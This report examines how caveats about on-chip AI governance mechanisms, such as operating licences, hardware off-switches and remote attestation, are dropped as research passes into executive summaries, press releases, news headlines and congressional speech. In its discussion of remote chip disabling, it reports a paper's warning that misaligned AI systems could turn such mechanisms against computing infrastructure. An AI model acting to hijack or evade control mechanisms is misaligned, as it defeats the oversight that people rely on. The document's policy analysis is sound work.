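# How technical caveats are lost when AI governance research is condensed for policymakers

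## Background: conditional findings and the documents that shorten them

AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties and technical controls meant to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Research on it often produces conditional findings, which hold only under stated conditions. For example, a security feature may work only if engineers harden it first, only against companies and not governments, or only after several more years of development. Each of these conditions is a caveat, and leaving it out overstates the finding. Most people who decide on AI policy never read the original papers. They read summaries, briefings and news stories, which omit some of the caveats.

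Research on AI chips is useful for studying how technical caveats are lost, because most of its findings are conditional and legislators are acting on them now. An on-chip mechanism, also called a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a security feature in an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act in early December 2026 to join the annual US defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported advanced AI chips or to monitor inventories of them.

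### What on-chip mechanisms do

An operating licence is a renewable digital key that a chip needs to keep working or to avoid slowing down. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, and build it from a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a short message that some authority signs with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so it can detect forged licences. Each licence also names one device and carries a running number, which prevents an owner from using it on a second chip or using it twice. The meter counts the chip's work, and when the count reaches the licensed amount, the throttle cuts performance until a new licence arrives.

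*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit-level version. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit across the chip, each controlling a minor but essential piece of logic. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the authorising party, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of logic. Petrie chose this dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

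Remote attestation is a cryptographic way for a chip to prove its identity and software state to a remote party. The chip signs a statement about itself with a private key that never leaves it, and the remote party checks the signature. The signing often happens in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor that protects the code and data inside it even from whoever operates the machine. Cloud companies use TEEs commercially to let customers process data on rented machines without the cloud company seeing it.

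Compute metering counts how much calculation a chip has done. AI chips already contain performance counters, but users can reset them, and a meter for regulators would have to prevent that. Location verification measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to arrive, which gives the maximum distance the chip could be away.

Governments' most immediate use for these tools is to catch smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country. Regulators would also like to check what developers tell them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators have no independent way to confirm the figure a company reports. A more distant and ambitious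 aim is to verify treaties, under which rival states would need evidence of each other's compliance that neither could fake. O'Gara and colleagues add a commercial argument that trustworthy location reports might spare third countries from wider export controls, which would leave chip companies with more customers.

### How ready they are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) collects the hardware proposals in the literature from 2022 to 2026 and merges those that overlap, leaving 20 mechanisms. Seven of them monitor, six verify and seven enforce. The paper rates each mechanism on four levels, which follow engineers' technology readiness scale from 1 (a bare idea) to 9 (a proven product).

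| Level | Readiness scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of power use, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Software-based location checks, chip registries, attestation that builds on commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches, attestation that can resist a state |
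| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only with cryptographic approval from several parties |

Remote attestation appears twice because it has an easy version and a hard one. For the easy version, a regulator could build on security features that Nvidia already sells. Making attestation withstand attack by a state that has the chip in a laboratory is the hard version, and it is a research problem. A summary that gives only one of the two ratings makes remote attestation look either easier or harder than it is.

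Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty, and self-regulation by industry. Domestic rules can rely largely on records that cloud companies already keep, but a treaty cannot. Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are also the least mature.

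That finding has two exceptions of its own, which appear in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Ansari also places on-site inspection and controls on the chip supply chain in the core of a treaty regime, and rates inspection as deployable today and supply chain controls as partly deployable. Someone who read only the abstract could conclude that all treaty verification must wait for new chips, but the body supports that conclusion only for the chip-based part.

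Ansari adopts an estimate from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Meanwhile, the leverage to impose these features depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that concentration erodes by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the most ambitious designs would mainly go into new chips, while older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

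Ansari's ratings also have caveats. They are one author's reading of public literature, without an expert panel, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along in secret. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more conservative rating. Software tracking is also coming into wider commercial use than it was in April. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its monitoring software. The hardware remains in the "requires R&D" row.

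### Open challenges

O'Gara and colleagues wrote their report after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They list protection against physical tampering among the open problems and write that it will need priority. Chip security has mostly protected the owner from outsiders, whereas here the owner is a possible attacker and has the chip in hand. They call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat it, and tamper-evident if an inspector could quickly and cheaply see that someone had tried. The difference matters because a seal that only shows tampering will deter a company or state that fears discovery but does little against one that no longer cares about being discovered.

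Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is nevertheless the right standard for treaties, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of diversion but cannot stop it remotely. A state could take apart individual chips in a laboratory but could hardly do so with thousands of them. The argument holds only if someone inspects the chips. Ansari also considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

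Protecting AI chips from tampering also poses practical engineering problems. Much of the existing work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and any enclosure has to let the heat out. Even rare false alarms from the enclosures will cause problems in a cluster of thousands of chips. A change to the chip's design could take several years to reach production, and manufacturers would ship growing numbers of unprotected chips in the meantime, which is why O'Gara and colleagues value methods that work on chips already in use.

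They also worry that a mechanism that reports on a chip could leak trade secrets or give a government new means of surveillance. They recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US government wanted as a built-in way to listen to encrypted calls but which never came into wide use. Limits on the size of any one cluster will also become much less effective if developers learn to train advanced models across many small, distant clusters, though licences and location checks should be less affected.

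### From paper to speech

Such a finding usually passes through several documents on its way to a minister or a member of Congress. Researchers write the paper or full report, mainly for other researchers, funders and the few government specialists with time to read a hundred pages. The same researchers, sometimes with an editor, write the executive summary, and many readers outside the field stop there. A communications office writes the press release for reporters. Policy staff at a think tank, company or advocacy group write the one-pager or briefing for legislative aides and officials, who may have ten minutes to read it before a meeting. A reporter writes the news story, and an editor often writes the headline. A legislator's staff write the speech or bill summary, which colleagues, voters and more reporters read.

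Not every finding goes through every step, and the order varies, but each writer tends to work from the previous document. If the executive summary omits a caveat, the briefing's writer can recover it only by opening the full report.

A claim can go through several retellings quickly. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia staff had said in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) is a rewrite of that story. Its text attributes the claim to Foster and notes that Nvidia did not respond, but its headline states Foster's recollection as fact. The headline also refers only to "chip tracking", although the bill allows options as different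 as facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chip itself, and one of these could be feasible while another was not.

### Seven kinds of caveat

Sorting caveats by kind lets us check whether some kinds are lost more often than others. Several of the examples here come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements.

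- Maturity: how close the mechanism is to working use. Petrie's off-switch is a design on paper, and nobody has yet manufactured it or attacked a physical copy.
- Adversary: whom the mechanism can stop, and with what access and resources. This is its threat model. Petrie designs chiefly against a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and treats a state that attacks openly as the ambitious case.
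- Time and cost: how long the mechanism would take to build and spread, and who would pay. Ansari gives years for the critical mechanisms but does not assess their economic cost.
- Dependencies: what else has to be in place. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a treaty body could keep known chips under control, on the assumption that every chip sits in a monitored facility and that inspectors at first have continuous physical access.
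- Scope: which chips, actors or questions the finding covers. The same authors consider specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, and technical feasibility but not law, commerce or sovereignty.
- Side effects: what harm the mechanism could do even if it works, such as leaked trade secrets, or one country's power to switch off another's computers.
- Strength of evidence: how much stands behind the claim.

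Strength of evidence is easy to overlook, since a number looks the same whether one study or twenty support it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, unless someone deliberately hides them, data centres remain mostly detectable down to a size of about 10,000 H100s, or roughly 10 megawatts of power. In a limitations section after the conclusion, they explain that the number comes from a single analysis, which used a classifier trained to recognise data centres. The classifier found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This shows that detection is possible at the larger size, but not that smaller sites are safe from discovery, especially by intelligence agencies with better tools.

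These kinds of caveat overlap in practice, so omitting a single phrase can remove two of them. For example, "Attestation exists today" is accurate about the technology's maturity but misleading about adversaries, because the existing version was never designed to handle a hostile owner.

### How a caveat gets lost, and how to score it

The plainest way to lose a caveat is omission: the condition is in the long document and not in the short one.

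Broadening keeps a claim but drops its qualifications, which researchers who study summaries call overgeneralisation. O'Gara and colleagues write in the body of their report that fast connections between chips are essential for training frontier systems "based on current training techniques". In the executive summary, they call such connections a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems and don't mention current techniques. The omission matters because a change in technique is what would undermine a limit on those connections.

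Relabelling replaces a precise term with one that means something else, as when "tamper-evident" becomes "tamper-proof". Even specialists use terms differently. Koopmanschap and Barten list "kill-switches" and offline licensing in separate categories, while Ansari uses "hardware kill switches" for Petrie's design, in which the chip stops when its licence runs out. A reader who sees only the term "kill switch" cannot tell which meaning is intended.

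A caveat can also be lost when a mechanism built for one purpose is proposed for another. Nvidia built the H100's TEE to protect cloud customers from one another and from the operator. Ansari quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that such features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A summary can therefore describe the TEE accurately and still be wrong to present it as a regulatory tool that is already deployed.

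Each caveat gets one of three scores based on the shorter document. It is stated if the document gives the condition specifically enough for a reader to act on it, implied if the wording hints at a limit without naming it, and absent otherwise. "Further research is needed" counts as implied at most, since the phrase would fit almost any paper. The report by O'Gara and colleagues is a convenient test because it has both an abstract and an executive summary.

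| Caveat in the body of the report | Executive summary | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers may be highly capable and have physical access to the chips | Stated, up to state level | Implied by a call for research on "robust" solutions |
| New chip designs could take several years to reach production | Implied: lead time is a "consideration" | Absent |
| Mechanisms could leak owners' data or trade secrets | Stated | Absent: privacy is a concern that the tools address |
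| False alarms could interrupt training in large clusters | Implied: "operational impact" | Absent |
| Decentralised training could get around limits on cluster size | Absent | Absent |

These scores involve judgement, especially in deciding between "implied" and "absent". Another reader might change one or two of them, but the general pattern would hold. The executive summary has a paragraph on open challenges and keeps most of the list in some form, while the abstract, at about a hundred words, keeps almost nothing specific.

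### Which losses count

Omitting a few conditions can make a finding seem much more certain than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operating licence scheme will work only if the chips resist tampering, manufacturers ship them in time, and governments agree on who signs the licences. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, independent of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A briefing that mentions only tampering leaves its reader with 80%, and one that mentions no conditions leaves the reader thinking the scheme works. Real conditions are seldom independent. With the same 80% for each, the joint chance could be anywhere from 40%, if no two conditions ever failed together, to 80%, if all three always did. The 51% is therefore not a forecast, but a reader told only about tampering is too confident unless the three conditions always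 hold or fail together.

Dropping caveats can also make a summary too pessimistic. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". A summary that left out "potentially" would present a doubt as a firm conclusion. Similarly, someone who hears only that attestation "requires R&D" will not learn that a weaker form, good enough for cooperative companies, is nearly ready.

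Every summary has to leave things out, because a one-pager with every condition in it would be as long as the full report and would go unread. A senator has no use for the number of transistors in one of Petrie's security blocks, for example. Omitting a caveat should therefore count as a loss only if restoring it might lead a sensible reader to a different decision. Caveats about a mechanism's maturity often meet this test. Ansari advises governments to fund research on mechanisms that still require R&D and not to legislate as though they existed, so a legislator who does not know a mechanism's maturity rating cannot tell whether to fund research or legislate.

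Whether a caveat matters can depend on who is reading. Senator Elizabeth Warren, summing up three chip bills in a sentence, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers only certain chips, accepts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism, and calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act takes effect. These qualifications matter little to a senator who is deciding whether to act against smuggling at all, but a senator who believes that the bill puts a tracker in every exported chip might vote differently, or ask for amendments, on learning that periodic audits could be enough.

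## Reports compared with their own summaries and press releases

If a caveat in a report is missing from the report's own summary or press release, a reporter can't have dropped it, because the same institution produced all three. CNAS published two reports on AI chips in 2024, and 19 researchers published a long paper on governing computing power. Each came with a press release.

### CNAS's January report

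CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) is the source of the development times that Ansari uses. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another research group. They think on-chip mechanisms could let the United States enforce its export controls more selectively and could later help verify international agreements. Their example design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and it had a current operating licence, if the rules required one.

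The executive summary is about 2,000 words long and keeps many of the conditions. One of its key findings is that much of the necessary technology is already in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Its examples are iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres, and security modules that stop people cheating in video games. These are easier settings than export control, because Google is checking its own machines and games companies don't expect to defend against a foreign intelligence service with physical access to the hardware.

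The report adds the qualification two findings later. Commercial versions of the technology do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, so they will need hardening before governments can rely on them to enforce export controls. How much hardening they need depends on whether the attacker is operating in what the report calls a minimally, covertly or openly adversarial context. Tamper-evidence might be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit the chips, while full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for visits.

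The summary also includes two dependencies outside the chip: a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips, and some form of inspection. The authors estimate that the main technical challenge, protecting the hardware against tampering, would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

The summary does not mention the further four years that Ansari, citing the full report, allows for deployment. If chip firms had started in January 2024, the work described in the summary would have ended between mid-2025 and January 2028. Adding four years gives an end date between mid-2029 and January 2032, and 2032 is also roughly when the concentration of chipmaking erodes in Ansari's pessimistic scenario. The summary comes closest to covering this when it says that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case". "Deploying"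 probably refers to the first protected chips, but a hopeful reader could take it to mean full deployment.

Ansari in turn drops a condition from the CNAS summary's estimate, which gives 18 months to four years as the time needed to secure one example design. Ansari applies the same range to on-chip metering and, in the introduction, to the immature treaty mechanisms as a group, including cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The CNAS summary has no estimate for proof of training.

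The press release that CNAS (2024) issued on the same day is under 250 words. One sentence describes the report's content, and six recommendations take up most of the rest. The release does not mention the kinds of attacker, the development time, ownership tracking or inspections.

The release also leaves out that users' privacy depends on how on-chip governance is designed. According to the summary, on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring, and privacy-preserving methods are the better way to build it. In the release, this becomes a claim that chip security features could help to reduce national security risks "while protecting user privacy".

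The web page about *Secure, Governable Chips* from IAPS, the partner institute, repeats the press release almost word for word and omits the same caveats, so comparing the two would not reveal what is missing.

### Limits that survive as recommendations

However, the recommendations in the January release imply that the technology still needs work. CNAS recommends that government bodies fund "crucial" research and development (R&D) on chip security and set up a red-teaming programme, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also recommends flexible export licences, so that the mechanisms can be introduced in stages, and says chip firms should "build and harden the additional security features" that robust on-chip governance requires. The matching recommendation in the executive summary omits the word "additional", so the release is slightly more explicit that today's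 features fall short.

The release kept traces only of caveats that already had a recommendation attached in the summary. The summary paired the need for hardening with calls for R&D and testing, and the need for allied cooperation with a task for the State and Commerce Departments. Ownership tracking, inspections and the development time had no recommendation of their own, and the release left out all three. One exception is the focus on data-centre chips, which was part of the first recommendation but was also left out. The pattern still suggests that whoever wrote the release was listing things for policymakers to do, and a limit is useful in such a list only if somebody can act on it.

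Readers usually can't infer a caveat from the recommendation based on it. Funding R&D is equally good advice for a technology that is 20 years away and for one that needs six more months of testing. Some recommendations even suggest the opposite of the caveat. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department use advance market commitments, which promise a market to companies that develop a product, and a reader could easily conclude that the product is nearly on sale.

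According to the summary, an early form of operating licence could be delivered in the short term through a firmware update, as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling is likely. But the summary also calls for substantial testing before anyone relies on the mechanisms in more adversarial settings, such as the export of controlled chips to China. The press release doesn't distinguish between these cases. A legislator choosing between a research budget and a legal requirement with a deadline needs to know which one applies.

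### One paper on compute and four shorter versions

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than data or algorithms. AI chips are physical objects, a few companies make them, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. The paper discusses 12 illustrative mechanisms. Four would make AI development more visible to governments, four would steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and four would enforce rules.

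The report's caveats vary in strength across this list. It calls all the policy ideas "brief and exploratory", but it calls enforcement through technology "highly speculative", with "unproven" feasibility and robustness. One enforcement idea would give several parties a shared "start switch" for large training runs, which the report says only extreme scenarios might justify. Another would let a regulator disable chips remotely, and the report warns that malicious actors, or even misaligned AI systems, could turn this against the computing infrastructure. The report's authors also disagree about which of the mechanisms, if any, are desirable.

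The University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped to lead the work, kept much of this caution in its press release, *Artificial intelligence*. The release runs to about 1,000 words, four times the length of the CNAS release. It quotes the authors' word "sketches", reports that they consider their suggestions "exploratory" rather than fully fledged proposals, and lists downsides that include leaks of proprietary data and economic harm. However, "exploratory" appears only after roughly 900 words, while the start switch, which Ansari places on the lowest of the four readiness levels, appears in the second paragraph.

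The press release leaves out the differences between the mechanisms. It describes both a registry of chips and the remote disabling of chips as "exploratory", although the report singles out the second kind of measure as highly speculative. The release therefore doesn't help a policymaker decide which idea to try first.

Cambridge also made several individual claims firmer:

- Sastry and colleagues write that an international chip registry "has the potential to provide" precise information about who holds how much compute. In the release, it "would provide" that information.
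- They describe how to add a unique identifier to each chip, cheaply and without damaging it, as an open question. The release has the identifier without the question.
- They say that they are not prescribing specific policies. Cambridge describes their report as "calling for regulation".

The last change may come from the choice of spokesperson. All but one of the quotations in the release are from Haydn Belfield, whom Cambridge calls a co-lead author and who says would-be regulators should look to compute. The release makes it hard to distinguish his advocacy from the position of all 19 co-authors, who did not agree on what to advocate.

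One warning is stronger in Cambridge's press release than in the paper. The release reports the researchers as saying that tracking chips could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". The paper's passage on the registry argues almost the opposite, that AI chips are so difficult to manufacture that anyone would struggle to build a factory for untraced ones anywhere near the state of the art. A footnote adds that existing factories seem unlikely to under-report their output, and suggests ways to catch them if they did. The warning may have come from a conversation with one of the researchers, but that part of the paper offers little support to anyone citing the release as evidence against a registry.

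Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarised their own paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, for the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They are specific about how mature the proposals are, writing that chips with built-in limits on how many others they can connect to at high speed "do not exist today" and that shared control over training runs is "more speculative". They leave out the remote disabling of chips, so they do not need to qualify it.

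Lennart Heim, the post's first author, also co-wrote a RAND working paper on hardware mechanisms published the month before the compute paper. The post contains the bluntest warning in any of these documents against trusting the proposals too early. Heim and three colleagues write that many of the mechanisms have "only seen cursory investigation". They call it healthy to suspect bias in a paper with several authors from OpenAI, and hope readers will "take little for granted".

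*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) adapted the same text in March for *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security. It kept both statements about maturity but dropped the warning about cursory investigation. *Lawfare*'s readers are probably more likely than those of a research blog to advise governments, so the caveat may have mattered more to them. The new title also says what must be done instead of naming a topic.

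The paper gives three reasons why compute governance might not work: algorithms and hardware keep improving, some dangerous models need little compute, and people will evade the rules. Its examples of evasion are chip smuggling, the use of chips that the rules don't cover, and access through cloud companies. The blog post and the *Lawfare* article each discuss the first two reasons but omit evasion. Both also state without qualification that the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". According to the paper, satellite images may not be enough to verify how a state uses its data centres, and a determined actor could conceivably hide one underground, though probably at much greater cost.

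The University of Cambridge's press release, by contrast, kept the point about evasion, quoting Belfield as saying that "determined groups will find ways to circumvent restrictions". On this caveat, the release was more complete than two summaries by the paper's own authors, one of which Belfield co-wrote.

The shortest version is a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *What role can "compute" play in AI governance?* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It quotes the opening paragraph of the paper's conclusion, which mentions the "promises and limitations" of governing compute. Three paragraphs later, the conclusion describes a number of the paper's ideas as "exploratory or tentative". The notice does not quote that part and contains nothing about how ready the ideas are.

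### The hardening caveat eleven months later

In December 2024, Fist returned to the subject with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri in CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. The paper was written partly to summarise the January report, and it has its own summary and press release.

The body of the paper plainly states the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms. It says that existing technologies must be "significantly hardened" against well-resourced attackers, and that the mechanisms remain "underexplored" in high-performance AI hardware. Rushing their use without research and testing could force hard choices between security and usability. An appendix says that operating licences do not imply a power to shut chips down remotely at will, and that the paper does not advocate such a power. The paper also acknowledges that some of the mechanisms it favours may turn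 out to be ineffective or counterproductive.

None of this is in the executive summary. In January, the summary listed the need for hardening as a key finding, under its own heading. By December, it appeared only in the body, and the estimate of 18 months to four years was no longer anywhere in the text.

The December summary does keep a caveat about side effects. It contrasts the secure module in Apple's devices, which protects its users, with the Clipper chip, and it acknowledges that some possible designs are undesirable. Perhaps the authors expected congressional staff to ask about surveillance before asking about laboratory attacks. The summary could have covered both, as O'Gara and colleagues cover both privacy and attacks by states in their executive summary.

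The press release that CNAS (2024) issued with the working paper introduces hardware-enabled mechanisms as security mechanisms inside data-centre AI hardware and then states that "these mechanisms are already widely used in commercial and defense products". The paper's executive summary states that *variants* of them are widely used, which refers to their use in phones and video games. Omitting "variants" makes the press release's claim about AI chips instead.

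The slip began in the body of the paper, which at one point describes the mechanisms as widely used and leaves out the word "variants". A little later, the paper explains that the mechanisms are common in defence, consumer electronics and finance but underexplored in AI hardware. The press release repeats the loose sentence and omits the correction.

CNAS's January and December releases both keep its recommendation to accelerate R&D. In the December release, the recommendation follows a statement that the mechanisms are already in wide use, so a reader could reasonably think the research is meant to improve a working product. The recommendation therefore hardly suggests that the mechanisms are immature, whereas in January it hinted that they were.

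### The seven kinds of caveat across six documents

The table scores six of the shorter documents on the same scale of stated, implied and absent.

| Kind of caveat | CNAS summary, January | CNAS release, January | Cambridge release | GovAI post | CNAS summary, December | CNAS release, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Stated | Implied | Implied | Stated | Implied | Implied |
| Adversary | Stated | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
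| Time and cost | Stated for development, absent for deployment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dependencies | Stated | Implied: allies only | Implied | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| Scope | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Side effects | Implied | Absent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Strength of evidence | Implied | Absent | Stated | Stated | Implied | Absent |

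Every document at least implies the caveat about maturity, and the three CNAS documents that only imply it do so by recommending more research. The caveats about adversaries and development times are the least well preserved, each marked "stated" for only one document. The row on development times is a little unfair to the Cambridge release and the GovAI post, which had little to omit because Sastry and colleagues give no development times in their discussion of hardware enforcement.

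Some scores are debatable. If "hardware security research" counts as a hint about attackers, the two December entries marked absent in the adversary row become "implied". Either way, only one document states who the attacker is.

Six documents from one field and one year are not enough to estimate how often caveats disappear. They also aren't independent, since four are from CNAS and Fist co-wrote both reports behind them. The Cambridge release has more caveats than the CNAS releases, but it is also much longer, comes from a university, and describes a paper that was more tentative to begin with. Any of these could explain the difference. Comparing finished texts also doesn't show who removed a sentence, or whether they did it to save space, to please an editor or because they thought it unimportant, though earlier drafts might.

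A few cases are enough to show that caveats can disappear before any journalist is involved, as they did at CNAS and in the authors' own accounts of the compute paper. They also show that a press release can include caveats, as Cambridge's does.

### Whether a press release only points to the report

CNAS could fairly reply that a press release is meant to announce a report, and that anyone who plans to act on the report will open it.

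This defence is reasonable for the January release, in which CNAS makes only one claim about what on-chip mechanisms can do and hedges it with "could help". The executive summary includes the caveats about attackers, development time, ownership tracking and inspections, but only the full report gives the four-year deployment time.

The defence that readers can find the caveats in the next document is weaker for the December press release, which makes a factual claim about how widely companies already use the mechanisms. The executive summary uses the word "variants" but doesn't mention hardening. The correction is in the body of the paper.

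Both releases also contain calls for action. In January, CNAS called for an executive order, new export licensing policies and market commitments to chip firms. An official could begin work on any of these without opening the report, and the list of recommendations makes that easier. IAPS also used the release text on its own page to describe the research, which further suggests that the text can stand alone.

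Lack of space does not convincingly explain the omission. The sentence "The authors estimate that protecting the chips against tampering would take 18 months to four years" is 16 words long, about the same length as the line in the January release that tells reporters whom to contact for an interview.

The abstract of the RAND working paper comes closer to only telling readers what the paper covers. The 81-page paper came out ten days after CNAS's January report. According to the copy of RAND's web page on Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the abstract says hardware mechanisms have "the potential to help" with US goals for AI. It then lists the paper's topics, which are the policy aims, the threats to the mechanisms, the ways to attack them and the possible protections.

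The abstract contains no results, so it overstates none. It also makes clear that attacks are a central concern, which neither CNAS release does. But a reader cannot learn from it whether the protections work. A policymaker would need findings like RAND's sentence about physical attacks on current chips, which Ansari quotes, but that sentence is in the paper and not the abstract.

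## The "kill switch" label in news coverage and in Congress

Within two days of the compute paper's release in February 2024, The Register, a British technology news site, called some of the paper's ideas kill switches. Since then, journalists, companies, think tanks and members of Congress have used the term for half a dozen different things. Some would stop a chip, others would stop an AI model, and one was a government order that did not rely on any device. Someone who learns that one of these is ready, dangerous or impossible can easily assume the same of another.

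### What reporters made of the compute paper

In their chapter on risks, Sastry and colleagues warn that "remote enforcement mechanisms like kill switches" can introduce security problems and open the way to manipulation. They cite a 2010 conference paper on smart electricity grids, "Who Controls the off Switch?". They call the mechanism itself, which combines remote attestation with an operating licence, "hardware-based remote enforcement". Reporters may have found "kill switch" in the paper or thought of it independently, but either way the proposal came to be known by a term the paper had used in a warning.

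Slashdot's *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches* reprints much of The Register's story, and the text under that headline is fairly careful. It quotes the paper's description of the licence and repeats three of the paper's warnings: criminals might attack the switch, reporting rules might expose customers' data, and requiring several parties to approve a training run might block AI that people want. It leaves out Sastry and colleagues' caveat that the enforcement ideas are directions for investigation, not "shovel-ready interventions".

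HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* also has several caveats in the article but none in the headline. Ryan Whitwam reports that not all the ideas are feasible or free of drawbacks, and warns that switches in chips could attract hackers or let reactionary governments shut down projects they dislike. On the scale of stated, implied and absent, the caveat about maturity is implied and the one about side effects is stated. CNAS's two press releases on its own reports were no better on maturity and left out side effects.

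Later articles kept fewer of the paper's caveats. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* credits The Register and explains the licence correctly, but omits the warnings and ends by calling remote controls prudent. Giant Freakin Robot's *AI Apocalypse Kill Switches Could Save Humanity* says that switches "will be fitted" into the hardware and "will prevent malicious use". Sastry and colleagues wrote only that modified chips "may be able to" support such controls. The article also compares the switches to the locks on nuclear weapons, but the paper uses that comparison for a different idea, which would require several parties to approve a training run.

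All four headlines also changed whom the mechanism is meant to stop. Sastry and colleagues illustrate remote enforcement with export controls, where the licence is meant to stop people who have obtained or used chips against the rules. In HotHardware's version, the regulator checks "the legitimacy of an AI" and shuts it down if it misbehaves. The paper's passage on remote enforcement does mention misaligned AI, but as something that might hijack the mechanism.

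The connection reporters drew with dangerous AI has a basis in the paper, which introduces the idea by discussing AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. A disabled chip also can't run a dangerous model. But resisting a smuggler with a laboratory is a different engineering problem from resisting an AI system already running on the chip, and the paper doesn't claim to have solved either.

### From "start switch" to "smart switches"

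The University of Cambridge's press release mentions a different switch near the top, the "start switch", which would let several parties veto risky AI "before it feeds on data". The release discusses remotely disabling chips separately, much further down, and only for "extreme circumstances".

A day later, The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) said the report proposed "compute caps" to limit AI chips and "smart switches" to end dangerous uses. The press release doesn't mention "smart switches", but it does have "compute caps" and a "start switch" in one sentence, and The Next Web has its two terms in the same order, also in quotation marks. Somebody probably misread or mistyped "start" as "smart" and then had to work out what a smart switch would do. The passage on remote disabling would have suggested an answer.

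Mistaking a start switch for a kill switch misstates who acts, when they act and what could go wrong. A start switch requires several parties to agree before anything happens, and the main danger is that one of them blocks a useful project. A kill switch could belong to a single authority, which could turn off a system that people already depend on. An official worried about abuse of power might accept a start switch but refuse a kill switch.

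The Next Web also left out that the ideas are exploratory. That word is in the press release, and the writer seems to have looked at the paper too, because the article describes hardware as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which is the paper's wording and not the release's. The article never uses the phrase "kill switch", while The Register and HotHardware used it and kept more of the caveats. Looking for the label is therefore a poor way to find careless coverage.

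### Opponents take up the label

Wired gave CNAS's January 2024 report a more measured headline, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), and the story covered the idea's technical and political difficulties as well as its promise. The excerpt CNAS then posted on its website left out the difficulties.

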